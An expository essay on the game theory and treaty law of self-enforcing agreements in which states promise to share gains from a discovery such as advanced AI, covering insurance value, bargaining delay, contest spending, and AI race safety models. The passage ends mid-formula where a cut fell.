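# Self-enforcing international agreements to share the gains from a technology one state discovers

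## What must hold for a promise to share a discovery to be kept?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that every party wants to keep at every stage, given what the others will do, with no outside enforcer. Treaties are natural candidates because no government stands above the states that sign them. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, took the lack of a third-party enforcer to be the essential feature of environmental treaties. Treaties about technology also lack such an enforcer. In one kind, several states are working toward the same technology, any of them might get there first, and they promise one another in advance that the discoverer (the state that obtains the technology first) will share the gains.

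In the simplest case, two states agree that whichever of them makes the discovery will pay the other a share of what it earns. Some years later one of them succeeds, and from then on it must decide every year whether to pay. It signed the agreement as insurance against the other state making the discovery instead. It no longer needs that insurance, but it still owes the payments.

The research organisation Forethought, in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), sketches a deal in which the United States and China agree how to divide future resources while neither knows which of them will gain more from advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Forethought argues that both should prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble between nearly everything and nearly nothing. But it concedes that a country that becomes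 confident of taking most of the resources for itself has a strong reason to defect, and that nobody more powerful can stop it.

### Three dates

At signing, each state compares the agreement with its outside option, meaning what it can secure for itself without the agreement. Before the discovery that option is a gamble: a state that stays out keeps the whole gain if it wins and gets nothing if it loses. The participation constraint is the condition that a state expects to do at least as well by signing as by staying out. If p is a state's own chance of making the discovery, and U the value it puts on an outcome, the condition reads:

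p × U(win and pay a share) + (1 − p) × U(lose and receive a share) ≥ p × U(win and keep everything) + (1 − p) × U(lose and receive nothing)

A state that signs gives up part of the gains if it makes the discovery and receives part of them if the other state does, so the condition is easiest to meet when both states dislike risk and neither is very sure of making the discovery first.

Neither state has to share anything yet when the discovery is made, but both must be able to tell that it has happened and who made it. Otherwise the obligation to share never takes effect. The discoverer's outside option is now the whole gain, less whatever the other state can take away in response, while the other state's outside option has dropped to nothing.

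Compliance comes up again every year after that. The compliance constraint is the condition that, once the discovery is made, paying the share is at least as good for the discoverer as withholding it:

(this year's payoff from paying) + δ × (value of the future after paying) ≥ (this year's payoff from withholding) + δ × (value of the future after withholding)

The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 100 is worth 90 today if it comes next year and 81 if it comes the year after. A payoff of 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

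Economists often give these two constraints to different parties. In Ray (2002), *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, a principal who can commit to the current agreement must be willing to take part at each date, while an agent who is free to renege must have no reason to do so. A pact to share a discovery puts both constraints on the same state at different dates, because nobody knows at signing which state will have to pay. Timing is also a problem for such a pact. Ray proves that efficient agreements of this sort eventually reach the continuation that is best for the agent, so the party who might renege can expect its largest gains later. In a sharing pact, the discoverer receives the insurance first and makes the payments afterwards.

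The conditions must hold together, because whether states expect a deal to be enforced affects how they bargain over it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models treaty-making in two phases: states bargain over which deal to adopt, then face the temptation to break it. If they expect any deal to collapse in the enforcement phase, they have nothing to bargain over. A state may as well hold out forever, or concede at once with no intention of complying. Fearon infers that serious negotiations should mostly occur where enforcement looks feasible. If so, the treaties that states did negotiate were generally easier to enforce than the other promises they might have made.

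### What takes the place of a court

When a company breaks a contract, the other party can sue. A judge decides whether there was a breach and sets the damages, and officials can collect them. A self-enforcing agreement has no judge or officials to do this. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) holds that a party stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Telser (1987), a chapter with the same title, adds that the parties judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred, nobody rules on whether it was wilful or accidental, and the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement.

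Ending an agreement hurts a violator only if the violator was benefiting from it, which makes a promise to share a discovery hard to enforce. Once one state has made the discovery, the other has no payments to stop, and ending the agreement would only release the discoverer from its obligation to share. The other state needs something else to withdraw, such as trade or supplies that the discoverer values.

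The threat against cheating is usually modelled as a grim trigger, in which states cooperate until one cheats and then never cooperate again. The agreement is an equilibrium if no state can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. To be self-enforcing, it must meet this condition at every stage, including just after a breach, because otherwise the threat is not credible. Fearon adopts this severe rule purely for convenience, and an injured state might not cut off a useful relationship for good.

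Fearon's model makes the arithmetic of such threats explicit. Two states divide a benefit of 1 per unit of time, z to one and 1 − z to the other. A cheat collects a larger amount, a, until the other side notices and responds, which takes a time Δ. After that both states bear a cost of non-cooperation, which can differ between them; call it c for the state in question. If r is the rate at which states discount the future, the period before detection carries a weight of 1 − e^(−rΔ) in the total and everything after it a weight of e^(−rΔ). The state receiving z therefore keeps the deal if

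z ≥ a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c·e^(−rΔ), which rearranges to rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

The other state's condition has 1 − z in place of z. So a deal is easier to enforce when states are patient (small r), detect cheating quickly (small Δ), gain little from cheating, and lose a lot if the deal breaks down.

Whether the promise is kept also depends on how the gains are divided. If a = 2 and c = 1 for both states, an even split survives as long as rΔ is below about 0.69. With an 80 to 20 split, the state with the smaller share breaks the deal once rΔ passes 0.51, because it loses less by quitting. For scale, a discount factor of 0.9 and a detection lag of one year make rΔ about 0.11. A pact to share a discovery can be even-handed at signing and still face this problem, because after the discovery one state pays and the other receives.

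In Fearon's model, states that care a great deal about the future gain more from holding out for better terms, so they take longer to agree. Earlier writers on cooperation had mostly missed this drawback of patience. Such delay could prevent a sharing pact, because the uncertainty that makes both sides willing to sign may be gone before they finish negotiating.

### What treaty law adds

A written pact between states would be a treaty. Article 26 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires the parties to a treaty in force to carry it out in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from citing their own domestic law as an excuse for breaking it.

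The Convention also lets states leave a treaty. Under Article 54 a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Where the treaty is silent, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 55 a treaty with many parties does not lapse merely because departures take it below the number it needed to enter into force. Under Article 70 a departing state still owes what was already due but nothing further, unless the treaty provides otherwise, so a discoverer facing decades of payments would escape nearly all of them. If one state commits a material breach of a two-party treaty, Article 60 entitles the other to terminate or suspend it, which is more or less the recourse Telser describes.

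A discoverer that wanted to stop paying but had no exit clause might argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this plea only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied these tests to a 1977 treaty under which Hungary and Czechoslovakia were to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary had tried to end the treaty in 1992, citing the fall of communism, the project's weaker economics and new environmental knowledge. The Court rejected the plea and held that such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases. By that standard a discoverer would have a weak case, because its treaty provides for the discovery. It might do better if the gains were of a size or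 kind that nobody had imagined at signing.

Winning the legal argument does not guarantee payment, however. A dispute over Article 62 goes by default to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. The Court can generally hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot enforce its own judgments. The UN Security Council may act when a state ignores a judgment, but it has never used that power, according to *A Primer on the Relationship between the Security Council and the International Court of Justice* (Wiheba, 2024). When Nicaragua asked it to act on a 1986 judgment against the United States, the United States vetoed the resolution. Wiheba also notes that states comply with most of the Court's decisions. But these generally come from cases the states agreed to have heard, and a discoverer with a great deal to lose could decline to appear.

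States have recently tried both routes out of the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Human Rights Watch, in *Landmines* (2026), counted 162 countries still in the treaty after Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine, at war with Russia, instead passed a law in July 2025 to "suspend" the treaty. The law relied on Article 62, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). The other parties formally concluded that the treaty allows no suspension and still binds Ukraine, as the Norwegian aid organisation NPA reported in *States Parties Affirm*. Yet Human Rights Watch found that Ukraine had acquired, produced and used new mines. The parallel with a sharing pact is loose, because a mine ban involves no payments between states and the pressure came from Russia, which never joined. Still, five states left and a sixth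 stopped complying once they judged that they needed the weapon, and the other parties could do little beyond objecting.

### A running example

To illustrate the two constraints, suppose two states are racing to make a discovery that will yield 100 a year indefinitely to the state that makes it and nothing to the other. Under the agreement, the discoverer gives the other state s of that 100 each year.

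| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Discoverer's yearly income from the technology | 100 |
| Other state's yearly income before any payment | 0 |
| Yearly payment under the agreement | s |
| Utility of an income x | √x |
| Discount factor δ | 0.9 |
| Cooperation value, in utility per year | k |

Utility, the value a state gets from its income, is the square root of that income, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. An income of 50 gives a utility of 7.07, and doubling it to 100 adds 2.93. A state with this utility dislikes risk, which gives it a reason to sign.

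The cooperation value, k, is the yearly benefit the discoverer gets from the other state's cooperation and would lose by reneging. It might come from trade, raw materials or military access. This cooperation exists with or without the deal, so it is no reason to sign. It starts to matter after the discovery, if the other state makes it conditional on payment. A discoverer that pays s as promised then gets √(100 − s) + k a year, while one that has reneged and lost the cooperation gets 10. The promise holds if k exceeds 10 − √(100 − s) by enough to offset the gain from the one year in which the discoverer can withhold payment and still enjoy the cooperation.

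The example simplifies a lot, most importantly by leaving the loser with zero income. Square-root utility is steepest at zero, so going from 0 to 1 adds a full unit of utility, while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05. A state that expects to be left with nothing will therefore give up a lot for insurance, and the example exaggerates how much both sides want to sign. Real states that lose a technological race still have the rest of their economies. Even Forethought's illustration of the AI case leaves the loser with 1 of the 10 units of resources it had before.

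The most serious of the other simplifications is that k stays the same after the discovery. A technology valuable enough to be worth a treaty could also make its owner less dependent on other states, and k would then shrink just as the payments begin. The remaining assumptions are milder. The income stays at 100 even if rivals copy the technology, everyone can see it, and moving money between the states costs nothing. Each state acts as a single person with a single δ, although the government that has to pay may not be the one that signed.

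## When will both sides sign before they know who will win?

A pact to share the gains from a discovery works like mutual insurance. If we assume for now that the winner always shares the gains as agreed, a state deciding whether to sign only has to compare the race under the pact with the race without it.

### What the insurance is worth

In the running example, where utility is the square root of income, an even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5. A guaranteed income of 25 also has a utility of 5, so a state values it as highly as the gamble. This amount is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. An equal split guarantees each state 50, with a utility of 7.07. Signing is therefore as good for each state as a rise in guaranteed income from 25 to 50, even though their combined income is still 100.

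The odds need not be even. A state whose chance of winning is p has an expected utility of 10p without a deal, which makes its certainty equivalent 100p². Its rival's is 100(1 − p)². Subtracting both from 100 gives the surplus, the amount left over once each state has just enough to make it willing to sign:

100 − 100p² − 100(1 − p)² = 200p(1 − p)

The surplus is 50 at even odds and 18 at odds of 90 to 10. At 90 to 10, the leader values its gamble at 81 and refuses any fixed split that gives it less. The weaker state values its gamble at 1 and would take anything above that. They can still agree, but the weaker state will get less than a fifth of the total.

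Under a fixed split, each state's income doesn't depend on which state makes the discovery, so a leader that unexpectedly lost would still collect at least 81 from the winner. A simpler pact requires the winner to pay the loser a set amount, s. If the leader had a 90% chance of winning, it would sign that pact only if s were about 4.8 or less, because it would be nine times as likely to pay s as to collect it.

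### Why waiting is costly

Forethought works through a starker version of this calculation for the United States and China. One of them gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the other can no longer impose a cost that matters, and ends up with 10,000 units of resources. The other falls back to 1. Utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning then has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0. A side with a chance p of winning expects 4p, its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p), and the surplus from a deal is

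S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each side values its gamble at only 100 units but would get 5,000 from an equal split. The table lists these figures alongside the surplus in the running example.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts (Forethought's model, of 10,000) | Surplus (Forethought's model, of 10,000) | Surplus (running example, of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
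| 0.50 | 100 | 9,800 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 6,016 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 3,688 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 879 | 2 |

In Forethought's model, both sides accept an even split if each has a chance of winning between about 0.08 and 0.92. In the running example, the range is only 0.29 to 0.71. The ranges differ mostly because Forethought's model uses a logarithmic utility curve, which makes near-total loss far worse than the running example's square-root curve does. Nobody has measured such a curve for a state, so the general pattern is more reliable than the particular numbers.

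Forethought also argues that the two sides should sign as early as they can. Its proof assumes that they share the same estimate of p and revise it sensibly as news comes in. If they expected tomorrow's estimate to be higher than today's, they would already have raised today's. So the average of tomorrow's possible estimates equals the estimate they hold now, a property that makes p what mathematicians call a martingale. The surplus, meanwhile, is a concave function of p. Its second derivative,

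S″(p) = −16 (ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))),

is negative everywhere, which means that the curve bends over like an arch. On such a curve, any surplus gained when p moves one way is too small to make up for the surplus lost when p moves equally far the other way. Jensen's inequality turns this into a general result: the expected surplus tomorrow is never larger than the surplus today.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 0.9, and news due next year will move it to 0.85 or 0.95 with equal probability. The surplus will then be 7,484 or 3,688, for an average of about 5,586, which is 430 less than the 6,016 available now.

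The leader may still want to wait. Suppose the two sides split the surplus equally no matter when they sign. If they sign at 0.9, the leader gets 6,989 and the weaker side 3,011. If they wait for the news, the leader will get either 6,254 or 8,154, a gamble it values at 7,141, so it prefers to wait. The weaker side will get either 3,746 or 1,846, a gamble it values at 2,630. But the weaker side can offer the leader another 200 to sign today. The leader then gets 7,189 and the weaker side 2,811, so both do better than by waiting. Forethought makes this argument in general terms and concludes that an early deal is best for both sides whatever the odds.

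That conclusion depends on the states being able to adjust the shares to fit the odds. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements with fixed shares. One party is favoured, neither knows which, and either can leave at any time. Suppose that staying out guarantees each party 1 a year, while the agreement gives the favoured party an average of 4 a year and the other nothing. If the parties are otherwise alike, each stays in only while its expected return is at least 1, so each needs at least a one in four chance of being favoured. The agreement would raise the average total from 2 to 4 whatever the odds, but it operates only while each party's chance of being favoured is between 0.25 and 0.75. Once the first payoff reveals who is favoured, the other party leaves.

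Bowen and colleagues cite the example of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, set up in 1995 as a final court for trade disputes. The United States disabled it in 2019 after repeated losses. In their model, the party that expects to do badly refuses to join. A sharing pact with fixed equal shares has the opposite problem, since it appeals more to the state that expects to lose the race than to the one that expects to win.

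### States that tolerate risk or overrate their chances

Insurance appeals only to states that dislike risk. If utility simply equals income, an even chance of 100 is worth 50, an equal split is also worth 50, and the surplus is zero at any odds. Real states come closer to this case the smaller the discovery is relative to their other income, so insurance is a strong reason to sign only when the discovery is much larger than the rest of the economy. In the running example, at even odds, the equal split is worth 25 a year more to each state than the gamble. If each state also earns 100 a year from the rest of its economy, the gain drops to 4.3, and if it earns 1,000, the gain drops to 0.6.

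For most technologies, then, the gain would have to come from something that the deal prevents, such as a war or a wasteful race. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the basic arithmetic. Two risk-neutral sides dispute $100. They can fight at a cost of $20 each, and each has an even chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. More generally, if side A wins with probability p and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize, both sides prefer to fighting any deal that gives A a share between

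p − c_A and p + c_B

This bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' costs of fighting combined. Risk aversion widens it, and a range exists even when fighting costs nothing, provided both sides are risk-averse. The same calculation applies to a technological race if a deal would save each side the cost of racing, but a promise to share does not by itself stop either side from racing.

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides agree about the odds. In Fearon's example, if each side is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Milder optimism can also rule out a deal. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.75, each demands at least $55, and together they demand more than the $100 available.

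Now put the same overconfidence into the running example. Each state thinks its own chance of making the discovery is 0.75, so staying out has an expected utility of 7.5. An equal split offers only 7.07, and both refuse it. They would accept a deal in which the winner pays 10, because each then expects

0.75 × √90 + 0.25 × √10 = 7.91

Both states prefer any payment below 36 to staying out, and both like a payment of 10 best. Overconfidence makes the deal smaller, but the states still sign. This too depends on the loser having no other income. If each state earns 12.5 a year or more from other sources, no payment suits both states when they are this confident. In Forethought's model, agreement survives much more overconfidence because losing is so disastrous. Both sides still accept an even split even if each puts its own chance of winning at 0.92.

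Fearon mentions that nationalist bias and the difficulty of forecasting how a new technology will perform could lead governments to disagree this much. But he argues that strictly rational states with the same information would arrive at the same odds. A state that finds its rival equally confident should therefore ask what the rival knows, and each side's private knowledge of its own progress is a real obstacle to agreement. Governments may not reason so carefully, and a leader whose advisers all work on the national programme will probably hear that it is ahead.

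### Holding out for better terms

A large surplus gives the states many possible splits to argue over. At even odds in the running example, both would rather have any fixed split between 25–75 and 75–25 than no deal. In Forethought's model, the acceptable splits run from 1 percent to 99 percent. The states have to agree on one split before they can sign.

In Fearon's 1998 model, states first bargain over a deal and then face the temptation to break it. The bargaining is a war of attrition between two states that each prefer a different one of two possible deals. Both suffer losses from having no agreement until one accepts the deal it likes less, and neither knows exactly when the other will concede. In equilibrium, each state is equally willing to concede now or hold out a little longer, because the chance that its rival will concede in that time exactly offsets the loss from waiting.

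If the whole benefit is 1 per unit of time, D is the gap between a state's better and worse deals, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of non-cooperation, and r is the rate at which they discount the future, the expected delay (when they do not settle at once) is

D / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − D])

The better deal is worth D/r more than the worse one over the life of the agreement. As the discount rate r falls, this difference grows and another year's delay matters less, so each side has more reason to hold out for the better deal. Patience therefore makes a treaty harder to conclude, even though it also makes the treaty easier to keep.

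Fearon illustrates this with the extreme case in which D is 1 and both costs are 5, so that the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average delay is one year. Halving the discount rate doubles the average delay to two years, and only about 39 percent of disputes end in the first year. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium, and in others one state may concede immediately.

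Fearon concedes that assuming only two possible deals makes standoffs more likely. When states can propose any division and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement, however patient the states are. When they do not know each other's costs, the theory makes no clear prediction. Two evenly matched states might also settle quickly on an equal split because it is the obvious choice, but no division stands out in the same way when the odds are 90 to 10.

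Fearon cites Cold War arms control as evidence. During the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, American officials argued that agreements without them were unenforceable, and neither side had much reason to bargain seriously. Serious bargaining began once monitoring was possible. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests, and they agreed to ban such tests in 1963. Reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to check limits on missiles. In the SALT I talks, which produced agreements in 1972, the main difficulty was settling who would back down on missile numbers and missile defences, and fear of cheating mattered less.

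Fearon argues that even in the 1950s, monitoring was not the main obstacle. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. That looks like a decision to bear the expense of an arms race while waiting for the other side to weaken. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued instead that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching, so there was no acceptable deal to delay. Dulles's memo supports Fearon's reading, at least for Dulles. But one long rivalry between two patient states cannot show that less patient ones would have settled sooner. For that, Fearon offers only rough comparisons: border disputes and civil wars often drag on for years,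 while governments quickly agree on short-lived projects such as propping up a currency.

A laboratory experiment in *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) offers some indirect support. Pairs of students divided a resource over several rounds. One player made the offers, and the other could reject an offer and trigger a costly lottery for the whole resource. The proposer's chance of winning that lottery rose from 0.3 in the first round to 0.7 in later rounds. Once the students had some experience, they rejected 51 percent of first offers when the game had a 30 percent chance of continuing after each round, and 63 percent when it had a 70 percent chance. The difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance, but it was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, where rejections rose from 45 to 61 percent.

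This mechanism differs from Fearon's war of attrition, however, because the students who rejected offers were about to lose their advantage and the proposer had no way to promise fair treatment afterwards. A state that expects to fall behind in a technological race could similarly have a reason to act before it does. If the winner's promise to share is credible, as this section assumes, a pact would weaken that reason.

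Holding out is more dangerous in a race for a discovery than in most treaty talks. If a standoff lasts while the odds drift from even to 90 to 10, the surplus in Forethought's model falls from 9,800 to 6,016, and if the discovery comes before the two sides sign, there is nothing left to insure. States that understood this might bargain faster. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only for a limited time, because a better deal is then worth less. But nobody knows when a discovery will come, and a leading state that thinks it is years away can easily persuade itself that it has time to ask for more.

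### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

The strongest reason for states to sign early is that they do not yet know who will win, but at that point they probably also know little about what winning will mean, and they may sign away far more than they realise. Forethought takes this objection seriously and distinguishes two kinds of regret. A state that has to share its gains because it won has no grounds to complain about its decision to sign, just as a homeowner whose house never burned down has no grounds to complain about having bought insurance. But a state that later finds it misjudged the value of what it promised does have grounds for complaint, because its reasoning was bad when it signed.

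The surplus calculations cannot account for that second problem, because they start with a list of outcomes and a probability for each. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a legal study of agreements made before advanced AI, distinguishes not knowing which outcome will occur from not knowing what the possible outcomes are. A treaty can fix payments only for the outcomes its drafters think of, and even those payments could become pointless if the world is unfamiliar enough.

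Forethought suggests capping what anyone can commit, and for deals between individuals it mentions a possible limit of 10 percent of a person's eventual claim on future resources. A pact under such a cap can still achieve much of the possible gain. In the running example at even odds, a pact in which the winner pays only 10 has an expected utility of 6.32, as good as a guaranteed income of 40. Having no pact is as good as a guaranteed 25, and an equal split is as good as 50, so sharing a tenth of the winner's income achieves 60 percent of the possible gain. If each state earns another 100 a year elsewhere, the same payment achieves only about 37 percent of a much smaller gain.

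Another remedy is to let the agreement expire. In a random sample of 234 international agreements, more than half had a limited duration by design (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). Koremenos also found that states use limited durations more when they face greater uncertainty and when they are more averse to risk (2005, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*). The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas when Brazil and Colombia dominated the market and African production was growing fast. The South American producers wanted to lock in their shares, and many African states wanted room to grow. A short agreement with planned renegotiation gave both sides a reason to join. By the 1983 agreement, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

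An expiry date works better for coffee than for a race to a discovery. Brazil lost less than nine percentage points over two decades, whereas a discovery could shift nearly everything to one state at once. Forethought points out that a state that is ahead by the renewal date can demand terms that reflect its new strength, which removes much of the insurance. States that see the date coming may race for a better position, and the original deal could collapse. A review clause like the one in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years, has the same weakness if the discovery comes first.

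Counting the treaty's term from the discovery instead of the signature would help. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the first 20 years of payments make up 88 percent of the present value of paying forever. If a 30-year treaty runs from signature and the discovery comes in year 25, only five years of payments remain, worth 41 percent of that value.

States could also agree in advance on grounds for cancelling the deal. Forethought proposes letting a future AI system, chosen by both parties, void a deal that was badly conceived given what the parties could have known when they signed. GovAI recommends a broader version, in which the parties agree now to be bound by certain later decisions and set standards for those decisions. A modest chance of cancellation only slightly weakens the case for signing. If each state in the running example expects a one in five chance that the clause will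 cancel an equal split, its expected utility falls from 7.07 to 6.66, still well above the 5 it gets without a deal. But the discoverer will have a strong incentive to argue that the deal was a mistake. The clause would need a narrow test and a judge whom neither side could pressure, or the chance of cancellation would be much higher than one in five.

All of these calculations compare a sharing pact with no agreement, and states might have better options. One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Forethought's paper, proposed that the United States and China build a single AI system together, with goals both could accept, instead of dividing the proceeds of separate ones. A second reader thought two governments capable of cooperating on superintelligent AI should first agree not to build it until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. Both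 states can prefer a sharing pact to an unrestrained race and still be better off with an agreement that slows the race.

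## What does a promise to share do to the race for the discovery?

The calculations so far treat each state's chance of making the discovery as fixed. But states choose how hard to try, and a state that will have to share the gains has less reason to try hard. A sharing pact can therefore change the race even if it doesn't limit research. Whether this is good depends on what the extra effort would have achieved.

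### A contest for a prize of 100

Suppose two states compete for a discovery worth 100 in total, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Both are risk-neutral, so insurance plays no part. If one state spends x, the other spends y, and the loser receives a fraction σ of the prize, the first state expects

100σ + 100(1 − 2σ) × x/(x + y) − x

Each state gets at least 100σ whether it wins or loses, so it competes only for the difference between winning and losing, which is 100(1 − 2σ). Each state keeps spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings. When both do this, each spends 25(1 − 2σ).

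With no sharing, each state spends 25, so the race uses up half the value of the prize and each state expects to net 25. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, each spends 12.5 and expects to net 37.5. If they split the prize evenly, neither spends anything and each gets 50.

Sharing saves even more when a small lead counts for a lot. In a Tullock contest, the general version of this game, each side's spending is raised to a power before the comparison, and a higher power makes a small lead count for more. By a formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), a power of 2 leads two contestants to spend 50 each in pursuit of the 100, which leaves them with no gain on average. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize would halve that spending. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races between states to build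 a hazardous military technology are also usually riskier when small leads have a large effect on who wins.

These results are for evenly matched states. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, find that when contestants differ in ability and each knows only its own, making the prizes more equal can raise or lower effort, depending on how common able contestants are. They also prove that giving everything to the winner produces the most effort under a broad range of costs, so sharing has a drawback if the effort is useful.

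### When the effort produces the discovery

In the simple contest, one of the states wins the 100 however little they all spend. That assumption might be roughly right for a technology that is nearly finished, where the race only determines who gets it first, but it is wrong for one that still needs a decade of research.

Suppose the first state's chance of winning is x/(x + y + 10) and the second's is y/(x + y + 10). The added 10 represents the difficulty of the problem and leaves some chance that nobody makes the discovery.

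| Loser's share | Spending per state, discovery certain | Spending per state, discovery uncertain | Chance of discovery, when uncertain | Expected net gain per state, when uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 25 | 24.3 | 83% | 17.2 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 14.1 | 74% | 22.8 |
| 34.2% | 7.9 | 10.8 | 68% | 23.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 6.2 | 55% | 21.5 |

Two states acting as one would spend 10.8 each. Without sharing, they spend more than twice that, mostly to take the prize from each other. With an even split, they spend too little, because half the return on each state's research goes to its rival. A loser's share of about 34 percent gives each state the right incentive. The best share is smaller for harder problems, falling to about 15 percent if the difficulty is 50 instead of 10. It would also be smaller if other countries benefited from the discovery, as they would from a vaccine, and larger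 if the research itself were dangerous.

*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) contains a more general result of this kind. A contract that gives the winner a set fraction of the reward and divides the rest equally among all the participants can bring everyone's effort to the efficient level, even if the contract depends only on who won. But the model assumes that the contract is binding. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) gives another reason not to let the winner take everything. It studies contests in which competitors can gamble on risky moves, some because they are behind and others to pre-empt a rival, and shows that a winner-takes-all prize is best only when the prize budget is small.

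### Safety and the Windfall Clause

In a race to build advanced AI, trying harder can mean skipping safety work. For this reason, GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists easing the race among the reasons a leading state might share the benefits, since sharing can make losing seem less bad.

The standard model of this problem comes from a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each developer chooses a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain if it wins, and 1, which rules disaster out. Safety work slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster destroys the prize for everyone. Enmity measures how much a developer minds losing. At 0, a rival's safe victory is as good as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If the developers know one another's capabilities,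 the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to this model. Under a Windfall Clause, firms promise in advance to give a large part of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. Losing then matters less, because some of the winner's profits go to causes that the losers also value. In the example above, if firms consider such a donation 20 percent as bad as a disaster, a pledge of half the profits raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.72, and a pledge of about 65 percent raises it to 1. The larger pledge also raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.87, because the prize is then certain to survive.

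The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. In the main example, two firms would each pledge their entire windfall if they considered donations no more than about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. They gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the fear of losing affects safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' last move. A believable promise to share the gains with the loser ought to weaken the temptation to catch up by developing unsafely.

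However, Bova and colleagues' model does not explain why the winner would keep its promise. They show that firms rarely want to abandon the clause once they learn who is ahead, which they take as a sign that the clause is credible. But those firms are still comparing a race under the clause with a race without it. A firm that has already won safely has already benefited from the calmer race, and in the example it could raise its payoff from 0.87 to 1 by keeping everything. Bova and colleagues concede that a winner might renege, and might even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves, but this does not show that firms can find one.

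### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, models the last stage of a race, when two identical, risk-neutral states must decide whether to deploy an advanced AI system. The system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and deploying it costs I. If it is unsafe, each state loses D, whichever of them deployed it. If σ is again the loser's share, the payoffs are

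first to deploy: (1 − σ)πV − (1 − π)D − I

other state: σπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state goes first or comes second, so it doesn't affect which the state prefers. Each state prefers to go first when V exceeds I/[(1 − 2σ)π], but going first has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − σ)π]. Tan calls the range between those two values the suicide region, where states deploy the system even though they expect to lose by it.

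Suppose that deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 0.8, and a disaster would cost each state 200.

| Loser's share | States race to deploy once V exceeds | Going first breaks even at V of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 83.3 |
| 0.40 | 62.5 | 104.2 |
| 0.444 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 0.50 | never | 125 |

Without sharing, the states race to deploy a system worth only a fifth of what would justify the risk. Doubling the cost of disaster to 400 would raise the break-even value to 112.5 and leave the deployment trigger at 12.5. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize doubles the trigger but also raises the break-even value, because the winner keeps less, and the region actually gets slightly wider. It closes only when the loser's share reaches

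(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

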